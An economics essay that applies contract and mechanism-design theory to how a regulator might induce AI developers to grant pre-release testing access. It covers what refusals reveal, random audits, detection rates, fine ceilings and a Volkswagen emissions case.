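A regulator that could commit to testing after every refusal would not need to learn anything from a refusal. Bien and Lanzi (2015), in *Contracting for information*, study a principal with this kind of commitment power. In their example, a manager has to replace a subordinate's computer hardware but doesn't know what the subordinate needs. The manager can ask, or can use the outside option of choosing without asking. That option can put pressure on the subordinate because the hardware chosen may suit them badly.

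In the formal model, the need x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The manager wants a machine of power x, while the subordinate wants one of power x + β, where β measures how far their interests differ. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the machine's power and the power that side wants. The manager commits to a contract that sets a machine and a payment for every need the subordinate might report. If the subordinate opts out, the manager buys the default machine.

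With no information, the manager's best guess is a machine of 0.5. If that is the default, the best contract for the manager has three parts:

- for x below (1 − β)/3, buy a machine of 3x/2 + β/2;
- for x between (1 − β)/3 and (2 − β)/3, buy the default machine of 0.5, with no payment;
- for x above (2 − β)/3, buy a machine of 3x/2 − (1 − β)/2, and have the subordinate pay.

The subordinate can gain from the contract despite both supplying the information and making the payment in the last part. If β = 0.1 and the subordinate's need is 1, the default machine would be 0.6 short of the ideal, a loss of 0.36. Under the contract, the subordinate gets a machine of 1.05 and pays about 0.16, and is still much better off.

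The middle part covers needs from 0.30 to 0.63. These subordinates would be fairly content with the default machine, so the manager has little to threaten them with. An exact answer is not worth what it would take to get, so the manager buys the default machine without learning more. The middle part covers a third of the range however far the two sides' interests differ, so the manager learns the exact need in the other two thirds.

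Similarly, if a regulator announced a standard two-month delay for every developer that refuses access, the rule would put no pressure on developers that had planned to wait two months anyway.

Bien and Lanzi also compare this contract with Krishna and Morgan's (2008), in which the principal can pay for information but has no outside option to threaten with. The principal always does better with the threat. By their formulas, it also learns more when β is above one sixth, so the threat is most useful for getting information when the two sides disagree a lot.

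The manager can do even better by choosing a worse default. With β = 0.1, committing to a machine of just over 0.05 instead of 0.5 raises the manager's expected payoff from about 0.03 to nearly 0.16, because subordinates will give up more to avoid it. Nobody would believe the threat without commitment, because the manager would hate to buy a machine that is useless for most needs. Bien and Lanzi leave what the manager might learn from a refusal to future research. Jullien and colleagues rely entirely on that learning, because their buyer cannot commit.

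In the running example, a law that required an outside test after every refusal would give the regulator this commitment. Both types would then expect to lose 20 by refusing, so both would give access without an inducement. The low type would lose 2 and the high type 15. The regulator could even charge a fee of up to 5 without making the high type prefer the outside test. The table shows the regulator's average gain if it pays the inducement itself and access reveals as much as the outside test.

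| Regulator's position | Inducement that brings in both types | Regulator's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot test from outside | Just over 15 | Just under 5 |
| Can test, cannot commit | Just over 2 | Just under 18 |
| Has committed to test after any refusal | None | 20 |
| Has committed, and charges a fee | A fee of just under 5 | Just under 25 |

With these numbers, most of the benefit comes from being able to test at all, and commitment adds a smaller amount. Commitment is also risky because if a low-type developer refuses out of stubbornness or by mistake, the law would require the regulator to spend 25 on a test worth 5.

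A regulator or buyer can also make the threat credible by spending some of the money for its own tests early. Schwartz and Wickelgren describe an argument by Lucian Bebchuk (1996) about lawsuits that cost more to bring than the plaintiff can expect to win. If the plaintiff pays the costs in stages, the remaining costs may eventually fall below the expected award. From then on she would rather continue than drop the case, and a defendant who foresees this will pay something to settle.

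A regulator that had already spent 10 of the 25 that testing costs on staff and equipment would need only another 15 to finish. Since the test is worth 20 at the regulator's original estimate of 40%, the threat would be credible even if the regulator inferred nothing from a refusal. Spending 10 in advance to gain 20 from access is a poor bargain if the regulator deals with only one developer. A permanent testing team can spread that 10 over every developer it deals with, which makes the approach much more attractive.

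### How a developer's access differs from a specialist's fee

The specialist is hiding good news about himself, that the chief executive will probably need him, while the developer is hiding a possible fault. In both cases, the inference drawn from a refusal makes bypass look more worthwhile, but the effects of bypass differ. If the chief executive trains her own staff, she no longer needs the specialist, so he automatically loses the work. A regulator that runs an outside test still has to deal with the same developer, so the loss of 20 has to come from something else, such as a delay or bad publicity. The bank is closer to the chief executive, since it can buy elsewhere.

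Waiting is also more dangerous here than in the original model, where the repair always gets done and the two sides are only arguing over how to split the gain. If the regulator waits, a dangerous model may reach the public. That danger can make the threat more credible. If catching the capability were worth 70 instead of 50, the outside test would be worth 28 at the regulator's original estimate, and the regulator would test even without a refusal from the developer.

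The chief executive can pay the specialist, but regulators rarely pay companies for access, so b usually has to be a favour. A regulator with no power over releases may have few favours to give. The developer also has to know roughly what the outside test would cost the regulator. If it wrongly believes the test costs 40, it will expect the regulator to back down if refused. It will therefore refuse, and the regulator will have to run a test that both sides would rather have avoided.

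The comparison is probably weakest on what counts as accepting. The chief executive can easily see whether the specialist has done the repair, but a developer can accept the offer and then give testers only four days with a heavily filtered model. Suppose this cuts the high type's cost of access from 15 to 2. With b = 5, that type now makes a profit of 3, and the regulator has paid for a test that finds almost nothing. The offer therefore has to specify which version of the model the testers get, whether the filters are off and how long they have, and the regulator has to treat a developer that breaks those terms as if it had refused.

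## What does a refusal to give access reveal?

The offer of 5 in the running example worked because the regulator could tell which type might refuse it. Economists studied silence before they studied refusals. In those studies, someone with private information can show it or withhold it.

### Silence as bad news

Suppose five developers have each tested their own model for the same dangerous capability. They put the chance that their model has it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, respectively. Each can show the regulator its results or stay silent, but cannot forge them. Each wants its model to look as safe as possible.

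If all five developers stayed silent, the regulator would assume that every model was at the average, 50%. The developers at 10% and 30% would therefore show their results. The average among the silent developers would rise to 70%, so the developer at 50% would show its results too. The average would then be 80%, so the developer at 70% would do the same. Only the developer at 90% would have no reason to show its results, and the regulator could infer its figure because it would be the only one still silent.

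Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proved it in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can leave data out or describe it vaguely, but he can't lie, and his commission rises with sales. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

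The argument requires a buyer who can check whether the salesman has reported everything he knows. A regulator can't check that about a developer's internal tests without seeing the company's logs. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's data points. The salesman then shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A regulator with six weeks and hundreds of test results is in much the same position, and would probably do better to choose for itself which results to see.

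Developers often don't publish safety results. Few of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis examined had any, which suggests that readers don't assume the worst when a developer stays silent.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers often withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. His explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast at all. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test in the example above, and their models also average 50%. If tested developers at 70% and 90% stay silent, outsiders can't distinguish them from the untested ones, and the average for everyone silent is about 59%. The developer at 70% now looks safer by saying nothing, so unravelling stops before reaching that developer.

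People may also be too lenient towards silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be lenient. Those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, both in the beliefs they stated and in how they acted.

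The threat in the running example can still work if the regulator interprets refusals somewhat leniently, since it needs to be only two-thirds sure that a refusal came from a high type. But a regulator that is too lenient will struggle to get the feedback that might correct it. It deals with few developers, and none of them refuse when the threat works, so it never finds out what a developer that refused would have been hiding.

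### Who would gain by refusing?

The regulator might try to avoid leniency by announcing that it will treat every refusal as a sign of danger. Cramton and Palfrey asked when such suspicion makes sense in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (1990), the working paper behind their 1995 article. In their model, everyone votes on a proposal, and a single veto returns them to the status quo, where they act on what they learned from the veto.

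After a veto, the others look for a set of types that would explain it. Cramton and Palfrey call a set credible if two things hold when the others believe that the vetoer belongs to it:

- every type in the set does at least as well by vetoing as by accepting;
- every type outside the set does at least as well by accepting.

A proposal is *ratifiable* if no credible set exists, or if there is one whose members are all indifferent between vetoing and accepting.

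The main example is a cartel of two firms that each know only their own costs. The firm with lower costs would supply the whole market, and the two would share the revenue. If the other firm learned nothing from a veto, every type of firm, whatever its costs, would join, since even the type with the least to gain would expect a profit of 0.0999 in the cartel and 0.093 outside it. But firms with low costs gain least from joining, so a veto suggests low costs. The rival then expects the vetoer to produce a lot and cuts its own output, which makes vetoing more profitable. The 44% of types with the lowest costs form a credible set, so the cartel is not ratifiable.

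What a rival infers from a veto can also hurt the firm that vetoes. Suppose the proposal is instead a small minimum output for any firm that produces. A high-cost firm would like to veto it, but accepts because a veto would reveal its high costs and lead the rival to produce more. A high-type developer that expects an outside test after a refusal agrees to give access for a similar reason.

The table applies the definition to the regulator's offer. When b = 5, the low type gets 3 from giving access and the high type gets −10. When b = 1, they get −1 and −14.

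| Types the regulator thinks would refuse | Its estimate of danger | Developer's payoff from refusing | Is the set credible at b = 5? | Is the set credible at b = 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low only | 10%, so no test | 0 | No, the low type would rather have 3 | No, the high type would want to refuse too |
| High only | 70%, so it tests | −20 | No, the high type would rather have −10 | No, the high type would rather have −14 |
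| Both | 40%, so no test | 0 | No, the low type would rather have 3 | Yes, both types gain |

At b = 5 no credible set exists, so the offer is ratifiable. The definition doesn't specify what the regulator should then believe if a developer refuses anyway. Under a weaker rule, the intuitive criterion, the regulator should rule out any type that would lose by refusing no matter what the regulator concluded from the refusal. This excludes the low type, so the regulator should suspect that the developer is the high type.

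At b = 1, both types gain if both refuse, because the regulator learns nothing and doesn't test. Universal acceptance is still an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because if the regulator believed that any refusal came from a high type, it would test, and both types would accept to avoid losing 20. Nobody would then refuse, so no evidence would contradict the regulator's belief. But the regulator would be attributing refusal to a type that would lose by refusing if the regulator tested.

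The regulator's suspicion is defensible. The high type would refuse if the chance of a test was below 70%, while the low type would refuse only if it was below 5%, so a refusal seems more likely to come from a high type. Some other rules for beliefs rely on such comparisons, but Cramton and Palfrey find those rules less appealing because the types assumed to have vetoed may not be the types that gain from vetoing. The regulator could avoid the argument by raising its offer to just over 2, far less than the 20 that access is worth.

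### Offers that some developers should refuse

Suppose b = 5 again, but an outside test costs the developer 5 instead of 20. The high type would lose 10 by giving access and only 5 by refusing, so it refuses. The low type still accepts, so the regulator correctly infers from a refusal that it faces a high type. It then runs the test, which is worth 10 more than it costs.

The refusal happens in equilibrium, without anyone making a mistake. The regulator gains nothing from the low type, because access to its model is worth 5 and the regulator gives up 5 to provide the inducement. It gains 10 from the high type, so its average gain is 5. Raising the offer to just over 10 would bring in both types and increase the average gain to just under 10. But if the regulator can offer only faster paperwork, it may have to accept refusals.

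This regulator could also get the same outcome from an offer that everybody accepts, by giving the outside test to any developer that reports a high estimate. Celik and Peters (2011) showed in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* that this isn't always possible, because some outcomes require a proposal that somebody turns down.

In the example, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Everyone knows Firm 1's costs. Firm 2's costs are either low or too high for it to produce at all, with equal probability, and only Firm 2 knows which. Profits are multiplied by 10,000 to avoid long decimals.

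1. Without an agreement or any new information, Firm 1 expects to earn 147.4.
2. A third party proposes that Firm 1 produce nothing, while Firm 2 supplies the market and pays Firm 1 69.4.
3. Firm 2 accepts if its costs are low and refuses if they are high, so its answer reveals its costs.
4. Firm 1 has to answer at the same time, but it will see Firm 2's answer even if it refuses. It would then earn 225 against a high-cost rival and 69.4 against a low-cost one, an average of 147.2.
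5. Accepting also gives Firm 1 an average of 147.2, so it accepts.

More information leaves Firm 1 slightly worse off on average, because when Firm 2 has low costs and knows that Firm 1 has learned this, it produces more.

If the proposal covered both cases and both types of Firm 2 accepted it, Firm 2's answer would not reveal its type. Firm 1 would then turn down the 147.2 it was offered, because it could expect 147.4 by refusing and remaining uninformed. The proposal therefore works only because the high-cost Firm 2 rejects it.

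The effect is tiny in this example, about 0.15% of Firm 1's profit. Celik and Peters raise it to about 0.4% by having the high-cost firm accept a quarter of the time. The effect disappears if Firm 1 starts out at least 80% sure that its rival has low costs. It also requires an outside option that depends on what another party's answer reveals. A regulator bargaining with one developer isn't in that situation, but one proposing a joint testing scheme to two rivals might be.

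### Information that comes out if somebody refuses

Rejections complicate the design of an offer because the designer has to work out what each possible pattern of refusals would reveal. Balzer and Schneider avoid this problem with what they call informational punishment. Before deciding whether to accept, the parties deposit information with a device that publishes nothing if everybody accepts. If somebody refuses, the device publishes some or all of the information, and the others inevitably react to what they learn.

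In the example from Celik and Peters, Firm 2 could tell a lawyer its costs and instruct her to publish them if Firm 1 refused. Firm 1 would still expect 147.2 from refusing, so it would accept a proposal that gave it that much, and both types of Firm 2 could accept the proposal too. Balzer and Schneider prove that this works generally. A designer can achieve with full acceptance anything it can achieve with some rejections, provided it has a suitable store of information and can write the results of a rejection into the proposal.

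The lawyer must publish when the time comes. Balzer and Schneider describe an established firm that knows which technology customers want and a newcomer that doesn't. If the established firm revealed this, both would build similar products and compete fiercely, so it would like to threaten to reveal it if the newcomer rejects an agreement. But once the newcomer has refused, the established firm would rather keep the information secret. The threat fails unless the firm has given up control of the information beforehand.

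This is less of a problem if the lawyer must prepare the information by a set method and can choose only whether to publish the result. As long as everyone agrees on which result would be worst, they will assume silence means that result, so she may as well publish.

This device can't draw on anything the refusing developer has kept to itself, so a regulator could use it only if it had someone else's information to store. Suppose rivals had deposited sealed test results on very similar models, and these results would show which type the regulator was facing. At b = 1, the high type would then expect a test after a refusal, so it would accept and lose 14 instead of 20. The low type would still refuse, because the regulator would open the results and decide not to test it.

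Rivals would be reluctant to hand over such results. They would have to trust the regulator to keep the results sealed if everyone cooperated, and the developer under pressure would have to believe that the regulator would open them after a refusal. A government agency may be unable to promise either, because its superiors can overrule it, as CAISI's did over its public reports.

### A mediator that sometimes refuses for you

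*Self-rejecting mechanisms* (Correia-da-Silva, 2020) instead has the developer reply through a mediator, which could be a lawyer or software. Very occasionally, the mediator reports a refusal even though the developer accepted, and the regulator can't tell this from a real refusal. How often the mediator does this depends on the type the developer reported.

Suppose the regulator offers b = 1 through such a mediator, which turns one in a thousand acceptances from high types into a refusal and never alters a low type's acceptance. Every refusal that reaches the regulator now comes from a high type, so the regulator is right to test. A low type that refused would look the same to the regulator and lose 20, so it prefers to accept and lose 1. Because nobody genuinely refuses, the mediator's false refusals outnumber genuine ones however rare they are.

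A high type must also be willing to admit its type to the mediator, which exposes it to a small risk of the outside test. A bonus of 0.01 is enough to offset this risk. A low type wouldn't lie to get the bonus, because the same risk would lower its expected payoff by about 0.019. The regulator could replace the inducement with a fee of just under 5, the same fee it could charge if a law required it to test after every refusal.

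The scheme also depends on a party being unable to prove that its refusal was genuine. Correia-da-Silva calls this crucial in *Trembling mechanisms*, an earlier version of the paper. Balzer and Schneider think parties often can prove it, by announcing a veto in public. An AI company could post its refusal on its website before replying to the mediator. The regulator would then know that the mediator hadn't made the refusal up, and would again ask who gains by refusing.

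The regulator would also have to run a test that costs the developer 20, in response to a refusal the developer never made. The developer would presumably sue, and a court seems unlikely to side with the regulator. Correia-da-Silva notes that the mediator is useful only when the parties can't bind themselves to punish a refusal. A regulator that can get a law passed would do better to ask for the outside test directly.

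### Innocent refusals

So far, developers have refused only when it was in their interest. Some would refuse for other reasons, such as to protect trade secrets or because they lack the staff to supervise testers. Another government may also have asked a company not to share its model. An order like the one that kept Anthropic's latest models from foreign nationals would give a company a plausible reason to turn down a foreign regulator.

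Suppose that 10% of developers of each type would refuse at b = 5 for such reasons, and that the regulator can't check those reasons. If every other developer accepted, a refusal wouldn't change the regulator's 40% estimate, and the regulator wouldn't test. Some high types would then refuse too, hoping to be mistaken for developers with such reasons. But if all high types refused, the regulator would test every developer that refused, and the high types without such reasons would have done better to accept.

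In equilibrium, 20% of high types and 10% of low types refuse access, so a refusal has a two-thirds chance of coming from a high type. Testing after a refusal is then worth 25 to the regulator, the same as its cost. The regulator tests half of the models whose developers refuse, which makes a high type indifferent between losing 10 by giving access and taking an even chance of losing 20. The regulator gets access to 85% of models instead of all of them, and it tests the models of half the harmless developers that had good reasons to refuse.

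In general, high types refuse twice as often as low types refuse for innocent reasons. Once half of low types have an innocent reason, every high type can refuse. The regulator can then be at most two-thirds sure that a developer that refuses is a high type, so the test is never worth more than it costs, and the threat no longer gets any high type to give access.

Excuses make a refusal less informative only if the regulator can't check them. If a developer says another government forbids it to give access, a letter from that government would let the regulator treat that developer separately. The regulator could address concerns about secrecy by testing on the developer's premises, and concerns about cost by paying for the staff who supervise the testers. These concessions cost money, but they make a refusal more informative because a developer that still refuses has fewer innocent reasons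 left.

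## Can an outside test that often misses keep a developer honest?

In the running example so far, the outside test always finds a dangerous capability if the model has one. Real tests miss some because testers run into filters or run out of time. The *detection rate*, d, is the chance that an outside test finds a dangerous capability that the model has.

### How often the test has to work

If a developer refuses the offer of 5, a perfect test is worth 35 to the regulator. A test that finds the capability with probability d is worth 35d and still costs 25. The threat is therefore credible only if 35d is more than 25, so d must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

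At d = 0.6 the test is worth only 21. The high type can work out that the regulator won't run it, so it refuses. The low type still accepts, so the regulator gets access only to the models that worry it least.

A cheaper test would restore the threat, but it would have to cost less than 21 if d = 0.6 and less than 7 if d = 0.2. Raising the value of a discovery above 50 would also restore it, but the value would have to reach about 60 if d = 0.6 and about 179 if d = 0.2.

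The regulator could also test twice. If each run misses 40% of the time and the misses are independent, both runs will miss only 16% of the time. The pair is worth 0.84 × 35, or about 29, so testing twice would be worthwhile if the second run cost less than about 4, which is conceivable once the testers have built their set-up. But a filter that blocked the first run will probably block the second, so a different kind of test would usually help more than a repeat.

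A weak test also leaves the regulator unsure after a clean result. At d = 0.6, a clean result lowers its estimate for a high type's model from 70% to 48%. At d = 0.2, the estimate falls only to 65%, so a regulator that announced the model had passed would mislead the public.

### Random checks

A law could require the regulator to test even when testing isn't worthwhile. The threat to test would then be credible despite a low detection rate, though that rate would still affect how much developers feared the test.

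Suppose the law requires every developer to report its estimate before release. A developer that reports "high" must give access, and a high type loses 15 by doing so, as before. A developer that reports "low" may release its model immediately. The regulator tests a share q of the models reported as "low" and charges a penalty P if it finds the capability. For simplicity, this penalty replaces the earlier loss of 20 from an outside test.

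Take first a developer that knows its model has the capability. Reporting "low" saves it G, but it expects to pay the penalty with probability q × d. It reports honestly if

q × d × P ≥ G.

With G = 15 and a test of every model, the penalty P has to be at least 25 if d = 0.6 and at least 75 if d = 0.2. If the regulator tests only one model in ten, these minimums rise to 250 and 750. Doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the number of tests. Since each test costs the regulator 25 and a larger penalty costs it almost nothing, on this arithmetic it should run few tests and set a high penalty.

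Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem in which an investor can't see a borrower's income. An audit costs money but reveals the income without error. If audits can't be random, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower pays a fixed sum and is audited only if he says he can't pay it.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better. Under the loan contract, a borrower who falsely claims he can't repay is sure to be audited and can be left with nothing, so he would much rather pay. The investor can therefore audit slightly fewer claims without tempting him to lie, and each audit avoided saves money. If the punishment for lying has no limit, audits can become almost as rare as the parties like. Townsend gives tax audits and the somewhat unpredictable timing of bank inspections as real examples.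 He calls the finding a major criticism of the fixed scheme that takes up most of his paper.

The regulator also has to decide whose reports to check. In Baron and Besanko's *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), a regulator sets a firm's prices without knowing its costs. The best policy is to audit when the firm reports high costs, which earn it a higher price, and to order a refund if the costs turn out lower than the report implied. Baron and Besanko found an important case in which the regulator can set the price without considering the audit, although the audit still depends on the price.

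An AI developer profits from reporting that a model's risk is low, so the regulator should use its outside tests on the models that developers call safe. It already has access to the others. This may be awkward to explain to a minister, because the testers will be working on the models that seem least alarming.

Once the rule works, the regulator will want to stop testing. If every high type reports honestly, a "low" report always comes from a low type. At d = 0.6, a test of its model is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = 3 and costs 25, so the regulator saves 22 each time it skips one. Developers can work this out too, and if they expect the regulator to skip the tests, high types will report "low" again. Even if half of the "low" reports were then false, a test would be worth only 12, and the regulator still wouldn't want to run it.

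Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, note that results of this kind rely on the regulator's ability to commit to an audit policy. A public lottery could help, with another body drawing the models to be tested and a testing budget that the regulator can't spend on anything else. Townsend imagined a similar draw from an urn whose odds both sides know.

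### Paying for a clean result

Our developer can only estimate what its model can do. A low type's model still has a 10% chance of the dangerous capability, so an honest low type will sometimes fail the test and pay the penalty. The regulator can make up for this by paying a bonus when the result is clean.

At d = 0.6 the test finds the capability in 6% of low types' models and 42% of high types' models. Suppose the regulator tests every model reported as "low", pays the developer 2.5 if the result is clean, and charges it 39.2 if the result is positive. After rounding, the developers expect the following from the test:

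- a low type expects 0.94 × 2.5 − 0.06 × 39.2 = 0;
- a high type that reports "low" expects 0.58 × 2.5 − 0.42 × 39.2 = −15.

The high type saves 15 by hiding its estimate but expects to lose 15 on the test, so it gains nothing from secrecy. A slightly larger charge and bonus would make honesty strictly better. Before the test was introduced, the high type's information rent was 15, because a regulator that knew its type would have demanded access. The charge and bonus remove all of that rent, even though the test misses four in ten dangerous models.

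The figures come from two requirements. A high type's model is more likely than a low type's to test positive, by 0.6d, and that difference has to cost the high type 15. The gap between the payment for a clean result and the charge for a positive one must therefore be 15/0.6d, or 25/d. The low type must also expect to break even, which fixes the bonus at 2.5 for any d. The charge is then

25/d − 2.5.

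At d = 0.2, the charge is 122.5. In theory, even a test with a 1% detection rate would be enough, with a charge of 2,497.5.

Riordan and Sappington proved a general version in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (1988). In their model, a buyer doesn't know a seller's costs, but everyone later sees a signal related to them. If the seller is indifferent to risk, the buyer can do as well as if it had known the costs from the start, provided that the signal has at least as many possible values as there are seller types, or that its odds change with the seller's type in a suitable way. The example has two types and two test results.

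The signal can also come from what someone else knows. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, consider bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks. By attaching suitable lotteries to the bids, the seller can sometimes earn as much as if it knew what the object was worth to each bidder. A regulator could similarly replace an outside test with a rival developer's report on a comparable model, if the two models were likely to share the same dangers.

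With only two types of developer, one bonus and one charge are enough. Suppose there is also a middle type that puts the chance at 40%. Under these payments, it would expect to lose 7.5 by reporting "low". If secrecy were worth 10 to it, it would lie, and to prevent that the regulator would have to raise the charge at d = 0.6 from 39.2 to about 52. If the middle type has its own report to make, that report needs its own payments, and developers of the other two types may make it falsely. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, find that three levels of payment can handle this better than two when there is a limit to what the other party can lose. To use three levels, the regulator would need a test with at least one possible result besides clean and positive.

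So far the regulator has tested every model reported as "low", at a cost of 25 for a test worth 3. It can instead test a random share of them and pay the bonus to every developer whose model doesn't test positive, including developers whose models it didn't test. The bonus stays at 2.5, and the charge rises, as the table shows.

| Detection rate | Charge if it tests all "low" reports | Charge if it tests half | Charge if it tests one in ten |
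| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 247.5 |
| 0.6 | 39.2 | 80.8 | 414.2 |
| 0.2 | 122.5 | 247.5 | 1,247.5 |
| 0.05 | 497.5 | 997.5 | 4,997.5 |

The scheme also needs developers to take part. If reporting were voluntary, a high type would stay out, since it expects to lose 15 whichever report it makes. The regulator could infer the developer's type from its absence, but would then need a credible threat to test it, and the detection rate would again have to be above 5/7.

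### What happens when the fine has a ceiling

The charges in the table are many times larger than the gain they are meant to cancel, and laws usually cap fines at much smaller amounts. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the regulator tests every "low" report, the charge has to be 2.6 times the gain from hiding to cancel it at d = 0.6, and 8.2 times the gain at d = 0.2. A fine of 3% of turnover can therefore cancel a gain of about 1.1% of turnover (about four days' revenue) at d = 0.6, and less than 0.4% (a little over one day's revenue) at d = 0.2. Twenty working days of outside testing could easily cost a developer more than either amount, although it would keep selling its older models in the meantime.

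For a start-up with little revenue, the maximum fine is €15 million, which could be more than the company owns. A company that would go bankrupt at a fine of €5 million has no reason to fear a fine of €15 million more, a problem economists call limited liability. Danau and Vinella regard the size of the punishments as a serious drawback of these schemes for the same reason.

Suppose the regulator in the example can charge at most 20. It can still use a small bonus to make the low type break even, but a high type that hides now expects to lose less than the full 15. Its expected loss is 13.3 if the test is perfect, 7.7 if d = 0.6 and 2.4 if d = 0.2. The high type keeps the difference of 1.7, 7.3 or 12.6 as information rent. To get an honest report, the regulator has to bear that much of the cost of access itself, for example by paying for some of the changes when its testers find a problem.

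Armstrong and Sappington describe another response to limited penalties, used with regulated monopolies. A regulator that sets prices gives a firm reporting high costs slightly worse terms than would be ideal, so that firms with low costs gain less by imitating it. Our regulator could likewise require a few days of access even from developers that report "low". The access would be a waste of time with developers that report honestly, but a developer with something to hide would mind it more.

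Risk is a problem even without a ceiling. At d = 0.2 an honest low type has a 2% chance of losing 122.5 and otherwise gains 2.5. The average payoff is zero, but few companies would accept that gamble unless the regulator paid them extra. The gamble also gets riskier as the test gets worse. The standard deviation of the low type's payoff rises from about 10 at d = 0.6 to 17.5 at d = 0.2. Amarante's *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that the seller in an auction can't extract all the surplus if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk.

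I would be hard to defend these charges in court as well.

If the scheme works, every high type reports honestly, so only low types that told the truth and were unlucky pay the charge. A judge may accept a heavy fine for a false statement, but probably not for an honest estimate of 10% that turned out badly.

The regulator also has to know its detection rate. Suppose it believes d is 0.6 and sets the charge at 39.2, but d is really 0.2. A high type that reports "low" then saves 15 and expects to lose only 3.3. The developer may well know the true rate better than the regulator does, because it can run similar tests on its own model and see what they miss.

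### Choosing a test, and choosing what to learn

The regulator usually has several tests to choose from. In *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) model a principal who hears an agent's report and then picks a pass–fail test. The chance of passing depends on the agent's true type. The agent can also fail on purpose, and the principal can't tell whether the agent tried to pass.

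Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards are strong, and the regulator can ask it to prove this in one of three ways. The table gives the chance of passing each one.

| Test | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 30% |

Test C is at least as good as A or B for checking this claim. A developer with strong safeguards is as likely to pass C as A, and one with weak safeguards is less likely to pass C than A. The regulator can also turn C into B by randomly discarding a third of the passes, which leaves pass rates of 60% and 20%. Ball and Kattwinkel call C "more discerning" for the type that makes the claim, and they prove that the regulator can replace A or B with C without losing anything.

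Neither A nor B can replace the other, because a pass on B is better evidence of strong safeguards and a failure on A is better evidence of weak ones. If the regulator had only those two to choose from, its choice would depend on how it planned to use the result.

The regulator can reward a pass but can't safely reward a failure, because agents can fail on purpose. Passing any of these tests supports the developer's claim, so the developer has a reason to try.

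Ball and Kattwinkel also apply the model to a seller who can partly verify a buyer's type. A buyer who falsely claims to belong to a group that pays less gets the lower price if he passes the test, and goes without the good if the test exposes him. At the seller's best prices, the risk of exposure exactly offsets the discount. As the tests improve, the seller's profit rises gradually from what it could earn with no test to what it could earn by knowing every buyer's type. This is closer to the example with a ceiling of 20, where the high type's rent shrank as d rose, than to the example with unlimited charges, where any d above zero removed the rent. A regulator with ordinary legal powers should probably also expect gradual gains from better tests.

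More information doesn't always help the side that lacks it. In *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning*, Clark and Li give the example of a retailer who orders from a manufacturer at fixed prices. Demand is equally likely to be high, medium or low. A small order is worth 10 to the retailer and costs the manufacturer 2. A large order earns the manufacturer 1 and is worth 20 to the retailer if demand is high, 9 if it is medium and 3 if it is low.

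If the retailer learns the exact demand, she will want a small order whenever it is medium or low, but the manufacturer agrees to the contract only if at most a third of orders are small. Because the retailer can claim that medium demand is low, the contract has to treat the two alike and give each a 50% chance of a small order. She earns 12 on average. If she learns only whether demand is low, she places a small order when it is and a large one otherwise, and earns 13 on average. She has no reason to lie, because a large order is worth 14.5 to her on average when demand isn't low.

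A regulator could be in the retailer's position if it couldn't resist demanding changes over every mildly worrying result. Developers might refuse a detailed test but accept one that showed only whether the danger was above some serious level. This can't happen in the running example, because the model either has the capability or doesn't. Clark and Li prove that when there are only two possibilities, the principal loses nothing by learning which is true.

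Their paper also shows a weakness in the bonus and the charge. If only the regulator sees the test result, it can call a clean result positive and collect 39.2 instead of paying 2.5. Developers that foresee this won't trust the scheme. Clark and Li show that a seller in a similar position can't extract everything from a buyer who could be either of two types, because her prices can't depend on information she could misreport. The regulator would have to let the developer or a third party check the result.

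### Volkswagen, 2014–2015

American regulators could already test cars and impose large fines when Volkswagen began to cheat on diesel emissions. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a model in the United States, and the agency relied on laboratory emissions tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test, so the official test had almost no chance of exposing the cheating.

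Researchers at West Virginia University ran the outside test with money from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, so they didn't need Volkswagen's cooperation. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, May 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens met the standard in the laboratory.

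Volkswagen didn't admit the cheating for more than 15 months. According to the EPA's notice of violation, dated September 18, 2015, the company told the EPA and the California Air Resources Board that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the results. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a repair. The California board tested repaired cars and found only a limited improvement, so it widened its tests and found that none of the company's explanations fitted the results. Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software, according to the notice, only after the two agencies made clear that they wouldn't certify the 2016 diesel models until it could explain the emissions.

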